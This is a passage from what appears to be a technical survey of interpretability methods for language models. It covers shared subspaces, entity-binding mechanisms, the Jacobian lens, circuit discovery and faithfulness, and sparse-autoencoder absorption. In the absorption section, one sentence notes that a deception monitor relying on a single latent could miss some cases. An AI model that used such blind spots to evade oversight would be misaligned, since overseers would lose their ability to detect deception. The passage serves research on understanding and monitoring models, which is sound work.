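| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.79 to 0.84 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count an index of at least 0.7 as sharing. All three averages met this threshold, although at least one run each on Qwen and Falcon3 fell below it. Four-dimensional subspaces transferred nearly as well as eight-dimensional ones. The future tense was not one of the original kinds, but a subspace trained on the past tense also controlled it in 81% to 90% of trials.

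Some distinctions remain within the shared subspace. The kinds of space form four groups: belief and reported speech; hypothetical and possible situations; past times; and fictions such as paintings and dreams. Probes for the kind of space transferred better within a group (0.89–0.92) than between groups (0.53–0.76). Belief, which formal semantics separates most sharply, was no further from hypotheticals than from the other groups. Subspaces trained on paintings were the worst at controlling other kinds. The real and painted colours also reached the output through different attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

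The result is less decisive for Qwen because the intervention came late in the network. Steele and colleagues intervened at layer 34 of 36, after the heads in layers 31 to 33 that do most to write the colours to the output. A subspace that late could be a common route to the output, like the diagonal in P. They do have evidence that it does more than carry a colour across, since the output usually changed to the original's painted colour even when the painting in the donor had a different colour. In Falcon3 they intervened at layer 13, well before the colours were written at layers 19 to 21. The index was lowest there, but transfer was still far better than with a random subspace.

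The same study contains evidence of separation. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed who got the object. Another, trained to change the recipient, also succeeded every time and changed the reported colour in only 32% of trials. In Falcon3 the separation was weaker, since the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of trials.

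In larger models, how much the past and present beliefs shared in nested spaces such as "Alice used to believe" depended on which token the researchers examined. At the token for the colour, a subspace trained on the past belief controlled the present belief almost fully, and vice versa. At the token where the model selects a belief to report, the past and present subspaces had no effect on each other.

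### Three ways to find the same answer

A model that reads a list of statements such as "Ann loves ale" and later answers a question about Ann must keep track of which name goes with which drink. Researchers call this entity binding. Most earlier work held that a model finds the right pair by its position in the list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed a swap to test this positional mechanism against two others.

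| Place in the list | Original input | Donor input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without a swap, the answers are "tea" and "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the donor's activation at its last token, just before the model looks up the answer, and put it into the original run. Each mechanism predicts a different output:

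- Positional: the activation carries the second place in the list, so the model answers "jam".
- Lexical: it carries the name Ann, so the model answers "ale".
- Reflexive: it carries a pointer to the word "pie", so the model answers "pie".

If the swap has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself. To tell which one the activation held, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the donor so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the original list. If the activation already held the answer, the model should have answered "cod" after the swap. It did not, but it did when they swapped one layer later. The model needs such pointers because each token can draw only on earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", information about tea can't reach the token for Tim, so a model asked "Who loves tea?" can't find Tim by looking for a name stored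 with tea.

With 20 groups of three items, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle groups, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the others, and answers that matched no mechanism's prediction tended to be close to the positional prediction. The reflexive mechanism mattered more when the question asked for the first item in a group, and the lexical mechanism mattered more when it asked for the last.

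To measure how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each group i a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore spreads its support over neighbouring groups, while the other two each support a single group. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the probabilities in gemma-2-2b-it, where 1 is perfect agreement. A purely positional account that put all its support on one group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

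The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. The binding mechanisms have different contents (a place, a name and a pointer) and work together on one question. This is a different kind of "several" from P, which has two vehicles with the same content and uses one at a time. Because the mechanisms normally agree, we can't tell from ordinary answers how many there are. Short lists don't help either, since position alone could explain the models' behaviour in earlier studies with two or three groups.

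### One content, many uses

One representation can also serve many later computations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such representations in Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how small changes in the activation affect the words a model outputs at that point or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives each word in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to output it. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of such effects. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions.

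They then swapped "France" for "China" along these directions and gave the model prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers to the ones for China. They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions and twelve swaps for each category. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, so the model may have been using another representation of it.

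Some tasks may not use content in the J-space even when it is present. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still spot a French sentence in it. The word "Spanish" was readable from the activations in all four tasks. Continuing in Spanish requires information about the language, so the model must use one representation of it for the first two tasks and at least one other for the last two.

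*Verbalizable Representations* also shows that a small part of a probe's direction may affect the answer more than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues made probes for facts that a model has to infer on the way to an answer, such as the country in a question that doesn't name it. Only about 10% to 15% of the probe direction's variance was inside the J-space. Swapping along that part alone produced the expected answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

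The Jacobian lens selects directions for their effect on words, so they unsurprisingly control what a model reports. Their role in unspoken reasoning is stronger evidence of a shared representation. However, the lens covers only concepts with single-token names and may miss other shared representations. Anthropic notes in its summary that most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

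### Backup components

An ablation is harder to interpret if the rest of the network changes in response. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so encourages a network to cope with missing parts.

If P had a component that added t to the output in context A only when h1 was 0, ablating h1 would change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that P doesn't use h1. The component would act like Martin's device that makes a dead wire live just before contact. Whether it counts as a second representation depends on the purpose of counting. It adds nothing to the output of the intact network, but anyone trying to remove the capability would have to remove it too.

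Researchers can detect compensation by measuring what each layer contributes to the output before and after the ablation, as *The Hydra Effect* does. They can also stop later layers from compensating by holding them at their values from an undisturbed run. Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this when they swapped the part of a probe direction that lies outside the J-space. When they held the concept's J-space values fixed, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the original effect had come from later layers writing the new concept into the J-space.

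Backup mechanisms are less of a problem for successful swaps than for ablations, because a backup that restores the old answer cannot easily produce the new one the hypothesis predicts. A failed swap is still ambiguous, since the representation may be somewhere else or a backup may have undone the change.

### Maps that fit anything

Interventions can miss a representation that the network uses because of backups, and they can also find one that isn't there if the alignment map is too flexible. DAS normally limits the map to a rotation, which can only turn the activation to a new set of axes. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions it can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each input produces a different activation at every layer and that every answer can be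 reached from every layer. Each activation then identifies its input, and the input determines the algorithm's answer, so a map can be built that produces an activation leading to that answer.

S is an exception because its hidden activation is (t, 0) in both contexts. The activation doesn't indicate which context it came from, so no map could make S look as if it had a separate variable for each. Real language models seem to keep nearly all the information about their inputs, so this limit on maps doesn't apply to them.

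Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their language task, the model had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models with random weights. It was also high in two small trained models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model.

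Most researchers allow only linear maps, because an unrestricted map can find any variable. This restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, so a linear map may miss real variables. They call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma.

Testing on new inputs is another defence, because the proof does not guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on other data. New inputs of the same kind are not enough, since the maps that fitted random networks were also scored on inputs held out from training. Transfer to a different kind of input is a harder test, and Steele and colleagues rely on it to defend the space index, along with a linear map, the comparison with random subspaces and the separation between reported colours and rule-based answers. Together these checks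 make an arbitrary fit unlikely. They are less useful for counting vehicles, because the diagonal in P is also linear, beats a typical random direction and transfers perfectly from A to B. Finding the two vehicles behind it would still require ablating h1 and h2 separately.

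## Testing by comparing circuits

The interventions described so far change a network's activations at one place. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour. It covers the whole route from input to output, so comparing the circuits for two contexts might show where their routes join. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified an early example in GPT-2 small, a small language model. The circuit completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, indirect object identification, has become a standard test for methods of finding circuits.

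### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers treat the network as a diagram of components joined by edges. The components are attention heads and MLPs. Unlike attention heads, MLPs process each token separately. Each component receives the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the diagram has an edge from every component to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and models with several billion weights have around a million. The usual procedure is as follows:

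1. Collect examples of the task, and pair each one with a corrupted version that changes or removes the right answer. In the sentence above, the second "John" might become "Bob".
2. Choose a measure m of success, such as how much higher the network scores "Mary" than "John".
3. Score every edge on every example by how much m would change if that edge carried its value from the corrupted version.
4. Average each edge's scores over all the examples.
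5. Keep the edges with the largest averages.
6. Run the network with the kept edges carrying their normal values and all the others carrying corrupted ones, and check that it still does the task.

Testing the edges one at a time in step 3 would take a separate run for each. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, describe a cheaper estimate for an edge from component u to component v:

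score ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (gradient of m with respect to v's input)

Here zᵤ is u's output on the original example and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient measures how fast m changes as v's input changes. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every edge. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the original and the corrupted input.

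Step 6 measures the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_G − m_∅)

In this formula, m_G is the full network's score, m_∅ is its score when every edge is corrupted, and m_C is its score when only the edges outside the circuit are corrupted. If m_G = 4, m_∅ = −1 and m_C = 3, then F = (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which is about the level researchers usually aim for. A circuit with F = 1 scores the same as the full network, and one with F = 0 scores the same as the fully corrupted network. F can also go above 1 or below 0.

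### What the average hides

Step 4 assumes that the network handles every example in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the procedure never tests this assumption and returns one circuit no matter how many mechanisms the network uses.

Averaging an edge's effect over contexts can mislead, as in network P, which carries t in h1 for context A and in h2 for context B. Suppose the corrupted version of each example has the opposite t. Corrupting the edge from h1 to the output then changes the output by 2 in A and 0 in B, while corrupting the edge from h2 changes it by 0 in A and 2 in B. If the two contexts are equally common, each edge has an average effect of 1 and both go into the circuit. The circuit is perfectly faithful, although no example uses both halves of it. If only one example in twenty came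 from B, the edge from h2 would have an average effect of 0.1 and might be left out.

Finding a separate circuit for each context avoids the averaging, but the results must still be interpreted carefully. In the table below, slot A and slot B are the places where the two contexts enter the network, and S is the network that carries t in h1 throughout.

| | Network S | Network P |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit for A | slot A → h1 → output | slot A → h1 → output |
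| Circuit for B | slot B → h1 → output | slot B → h2 → output |
| Edges in both circuits | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Faithfulness of A's circuit in B | 0 | 0 |

A's circuit fails in B even in S, where the two contexts share a vehicle, because the circuit excludes the edge from slot B to h1, so h1 receives the corrupted value. So when a circuit doesn't transfer, it may differ from the other context's circuit only in how information reaches a shared vehicle. Counting shared edges does distinguish S from P here.

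### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed tasks to test whether the procedure would detect the mixture. They ran it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 600 examples, half of them arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 =", and half entity binding, with objects in boxes instead of people and their drinks. They kept the top 5% of edges and tested the resulting circuit on new examples of each task. They did the same for circuits found on one task alone.

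| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly the two single-task circuits put together, so the bottom row alone doesn't establish that the model has one mechanism for both tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the arithmetic one, 55% are only in the entity-binding one, and 2% are in neither.

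The same thing happened, to varying degrees, in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. With the estimate that takes less compute, it happened in seven of nine. One exception was arithmetic with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the procedure had in effect found a circuit for arithmetic alone. Averaging can merge two mechanisms into what looks like one circuit, or leave one of them out, and a high faithfulness score on the mixture doesn't show how many there are.

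### Variants of one task

Even a dataset for a single task might contain examples that the model handles differently. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some were harder, with more people or more boxes, while others changed the wording or asked about a box in a different place in the list. Others changed the subject matter, for instance by replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task.

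A circuit found on variant i fails to transfer to variant j if it falls too far short of j's own circuit on j's examples:

shortfall = F(circuit i, examples j) − F(circuit j, examples j), with the sign reversed

The threshold is the amount by which faithfulness would vary if the test examples were drawn again, typically about 0.06. The results for 136 pairs of variants, in three models, were:

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
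|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list, every circuit transferred.

One-way transfer, the most common result, has two possible explanations. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the last of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit for the first box scored 0.27 on them. On first-box questions, the last-box circuit did at least as well as the first-box circuit. The last-box mechanism may include all of the first-box mechanism and more. Alternatively, the two mechanisms may be different but share a part that is nearly enough to answer first-box questions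 and far from enough to answer last-box ones.

Comparing the circuits' edges doesn't show which explanation is right. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's edges, so neither can contain the other unless they are identical. The usual measure of edge overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.55 share about 71% of their edges.

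The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. In GPT-2, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Names and letters also failed in both directions in the other two models. But these failures were partial, and the median overlap among the seven pairs was still 0.45, compared with 0.026 for random sets of edges.

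Some of the seven may be due to chance. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth box fell short on the fourth by 5.9 percentage points, just above the threshold of 5.3. The threshold accounts only for variation from the choice of test examples, and finding the circuit on different examples would add more. When Rai and colleagues split the examples of a single variant in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58.

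All three entity-binding pairs involve the last box. Two compare it with a box in the middle, which fits the earlier finding that models rely mainly on position at the ends of a list and use other binding mechanisms more in the middle. The third compares the last box with the first, which that finding doesn't explain.

### Grouping examples first

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the examples before averaging. For each example, they record which edges account for 99% of the total score and compress that record to 20 numbers. They then use a standard clustering method to group examples with similar records, and find a circuit for each group in the usual way. The method uses no information about which task or variant an example came from.

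In all three models, every group formed from a mixture of tasks contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2, circuits from groups of indirect-object examples worked on that task and scored near zero on sequence completion, and vice versa. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks.

Within a task, the method did best on the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. It put the two variants in different groups every time, and in four of the seven pairs the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants. With random groups, this happened in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also helped the method by setting the number of groups to the number of variants. When they used a statistical rule to set the number instead, the method typically produced about ten groups where there were two or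 three variants.

They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms because the edge scores are estimates and the groups depend on the choice of clustering method. The test is to check which examples each circuit explains. Network S suggests a third reason to treat the groups as hypotheses. Examples from A and B use different edges into h1, so this method would probably separate them even though they share a vehicle.

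### Two ways to repeat a phrase

Rai and colleagues changed the examples but kept the task the same. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) also kept the output the same, using pairs of prompts that led Pythia-1.4B to repeat the same text. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. To produce such loops naturally, Mahaut and Franzon gave the model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences written by people, and 82% of the continuations contained repetitions. They then wrote the repeated phrase from each loop twice in a new prompt, and the model continued the pattern, which is a simple case of in-context learning.

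Mahaut and Franzon estimated how strongly each attention head's output favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely alternative. One head in layer 4 and another in layer 9 favoured the loop both after natural text and after the written prompts. After natural text, these heads favoured it most strongly only once the phrase had appeared twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that once a natural loop has started, it gives the model the same pattern to copy as the written prompts do.

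Other heads were specific to one condition. A head in layer 8 promoted the loop after natural text but worked against it in the copying prompts. A head in layer 10 promoted it in the copying prompts and did very little after natural text. The model's confidence was high from the start after natural text, but low at first in the copying prompts.

This pattern resembles network M, which has one signal shared by both contexts and another specific to each. The evidence is weaker than for the circuits above because the analysis measured what each head favoured but didn't ablate any heads. It shows which heads push towards repetition, but not whether the model would stop repeating without them.

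### When overlap and transfer disagree

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a network of regions for language, separate from those for reasoning and mathematics. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five language models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as recalling a country's capital. For each task, they found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

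| Tasks compared | Median edge overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The circuits for formal tasks share little more with each other than with the rest, so by overlap the models have no single network for formal language. Transfer scores are also low everywhere, but when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The division was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

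The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally, whereas transfer depends more on the edges that matter most to the task. Hanna and colleagues defend transfer as a valid measure of similarity for this reason. Overlap also depends on circuit size. On average, the circuit for verb agreement had 0.71% of a model's edges and the circuit for remembering the colours of objects had 3.00%. Circuits of those sizes could not have an overlap above 0.24 even if the larger contained the smaller. But transfer can miss a shared vehicle, as it does in network S, so it seems safer to report both measures.

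Shared edges may also have little to do with either task. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's MLPs, and most of the edges shared by all the circuits connected one MLP to another. Removing this "MLP backbone" from the comparison at least halved the size of the circuits, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

If one ablation lowers performance on two tasks, that is weak evidence that they share a mechanism specific to them, since the ablation may have damaged something that most tasks need. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models and found that circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of a task. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were more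 specific to their tasks but varied much more between examples.

Two circuits can use the same component for different purposes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that circuits for different tasks reuse the same attention heads. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco (2026) also examined the signals passed between heads. His method finds a circuit from a single run on a single prompt, so averaging across prompts can't hide differences. When he compared indirect object identification in four languages, the models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. A shared head is therefore not enough to establish a shared vehicle, because the vehicle is the signal that the head reads or writes.

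### Several circuits for the same inputs

The differences so far have been between contexts, but several circuits may also reproduce a network's behaviour on one fixed set of inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks trained on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

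Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They looked for what they call sheaves, which are circuits that can identify the indirect object when every other edge is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both ranked the right name higher in every example. Further searches produced 20 good circuits, with fewer and fewer edges common to all of them, and one circuit with only three edges. The search still found good circuits when any one of those three edges was unavailable, so none of the three was essential.

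Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to account for a behaviour. They say that, unlike backup components, the different circuits for a behaviour coexist in the normal network.

Their own results give some reason to doubt that the normal network uses both circuits. When they removed the first circuit's edges and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Yet the remaining network still had all of the second circuit's edges except the 96 it shares with the first. The second circuit can do the task alone, so perhaps the shared edges are crucial, or perhaps other edges in the network interfere. In either case, the intact network need not rely on a set of edges just because those edges can do the task.

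If many circuits would fit each context, two searches might return different ones even when the network does the same thing in both contexts. A low overlap is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the 0.58 that Rai and colleagues found between halves of the same variant. Researchers may not need a unique circuit, depending on what they want it for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. Several different circuits could meet that standard.

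### The same ability in different networks

Whether one network has several circuits for an ability is a separate question from whether different networks have different circuits for it. Each network might have a single circuit that differs from every other network's, or all networks might have the same two circuits.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three language models that each use about a billion weights at a time. Xu ablated three kinds of attention head that researchers associate with indirect object identification. Previous-token heads attend to the previous token, subject-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and make it less likely, and name-mover heads attend to the correct name. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

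| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Subject-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Each model depended most on a different kind of head, so a circuit found in one model doesn't reliably predict the circuit in another. The details are uncertain, though, because Xu reports that GPT-2 small fails at this task, preferring the correct name in only 57% of prompts, while Rai and colleagues report about 99% accuracy on similar sentences.

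Xu also sees two routes within Pythia, but his results fit a single route with an early and a late stage at least as well. Ablating the name-mover and subject-inhibition heads together cut accuracy by 53 points and made the model favour the wrong name on average. Xu takes this as evidence of a late route that can produce the answer by itself, alongside an early one through the previous-token heads. But if the late route were enough alone, ablating the early heads should not have cut accuracy by 82 points.

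## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Attention heads and MLPs are awkward units for counting representations because one component often does several unrelated jobs. A sparse autoencoder, which offers different units, is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long, learned dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction in activation space. If every latent stood for exactly one thing that the network represents, researchers could count a model's representations of truth by counting its latents for truth.

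### The objective

Given an activation x, the autoencoder calculates a value for each latent and then rebuilds the activation from those values:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ turns negative values into zeros, and a latent fires when its value is above zero. The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions, usually of length 1. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make this quantity small:

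‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S is often the sum of the latents' values and the researcher chooses the weight λ. A design called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 small. In every dictionary, only about 35 to 44 latents fired at a time on average.

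The method is based on the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions. Any one input involves only a few of those concepts, so expressing the network's activations as a sum of a few directions might recover them.

Counting latents this way distinguishes networks S and P. We leave out the constants b for simplicity. Latents can't be negative, so "true" and "false" need separate ones. S uses (t, 0) in both contexts, so it needs two latents, along (1, 0) and (−1, 0). P moves t to the second entry in context B, so it needs four if each input should activate only one.

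Such counts would be reliable in general only if latents were what Leask and colleagues call canonical units. These are unique (there is only one correct list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no entry divides into smaller ones).

### How a larger dictionary splits a latent

The first sign of a problem was splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary it became three latents, for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

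Network M, whose activation is (t, t, 0) in context A and (t, 0, t) in context B, shows how splitting can hide a shared vehicle. Here are three possible dictionaries for it, again without the constants:

| Latents | Number of latents | Firing per input | Reconstruction error | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" and "false" | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| "True" and "false" for each context | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
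| "True" and "false" for each of h1, h2 and h3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the third dictionary has latents for the shared vehicle h1. But the second reconstructs the activations equally well at a lower penalty, so training favours it even if there is room for all six. M then gets four latents, as does P, which has no shared vehicle. The sharing shows only in the angle between latents. The directions for "true in A" and "true in B", (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), are 60° apart in M, while the corresponding directions in P are 90° apart.

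*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies of features. If so, finding separate latents for commas and full stops is not evidence that the network lacks a general representation of punctuation.

### The latent that missed "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a less visible problem while studying how a model knows the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B and the dictionaries Google DeepMind had released for it. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations to detect words starting with that letter, then looked for latents that did the same. Some letters were split across more than one latent. In one dictionary, for example, latent 7112 fired on words that start with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on words that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues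 were not very concerned by this, since both latents are easy to find and interpret.

Latent 6510 in another dictionary seemed to detect words that start with S, and it did so fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of real cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1.) But it did not fire on "short", which the model could spell. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead.

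Latent 1085 had taken over representing the initial S. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, only about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of "starts with S" to the activation. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. Chanin and colleagues then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, and the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

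They call this absorption. The arithmetic is the same as in M. If "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and each has a strength of 1, firing both latents adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single latent along the sum of the two directions adds only √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs the activation just as well. Since "short" always starts with S, the general latent can stay off for that word without making the reconstruction worse.

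To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Find the latent, or the few split latents, that best track a given first letter.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents fires, up to a sample of 200 per letter.
3. For each word, estimate how much ablating each latent changes the model's score for the right letter, compared with its average score for the other letters.
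4. Count an absorption if the latent whose ablation does the most damage has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words starting with the letter that the probe had classified correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some for Qwen and Llama models, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives average rates of up to about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but their measure probably underestimates absorption. It misses cases in which several latents together take over from the general latent, or in which the general latent fires weakly instead of not at all.

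Absorption is a bigger problem than splitting for counting features, because the general latent still looks intact. Someone who inspected latent 6510 would conclude that one latent represents an initial S, and would not know which words were exceptions. A deception monitor that relied on a single latent could similarly miss some cases.

### Designs that keep general latents

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective to discourage absorption. They choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … and require the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first m₂, and so on. The reconstruction part of the objective becomes a sum over these nested dictionaries:

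Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first m₁ latents and "short" comes later. If the general latent did not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that word badly, and the later latent could not make up for it.

On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the general latents in a Matryoshka dictionary kept firing when the specific ones did, unlike those in a standard dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues also trained standard dictionaries on a small model of children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her" and girls' names, including "Lily". In the dictionary with 1,000, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption than standard ones but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. *Attribution-Guided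 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the design also reduces splitting but does not fully solve either problem. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary, with conditions on both when a child latent fires and what it adds to its parent's reconstruction.

None of this removes the researcher's influence on the count. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a general concept with k specific ones active under it, each adding a part of size α to the activation. A dictionary can represent the whole family by one shared latent or keep the specific parts. The cheaper option changes at

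λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

The shared latent alone leaves an error of kα² and incurs one unit of penalty, whereas k specific latents leave no error and incur k units. With two specific concepts of size 0.5, the two options have equal loss at λ = 0.5. A researcher using the same activations would get the specific latents with λ set at 0.4 and the shared latent with λ set at 0.6.

### Incomplete when small, composite when large

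If small dictionaries merge concepts and large ones split them, an intermediate size might be right. Leask and colleagues tested this by stitching, which means adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. They found two kinds of latent in the larger dictionary. Novel latents reduce the error because they carry information that the smaller dictionary lacks. Reconstruction latents increase it because they duplicate information that the smaller dictionary already represents. Swapping them in for their counterparts in the smaller dictionary avoids this duplication.

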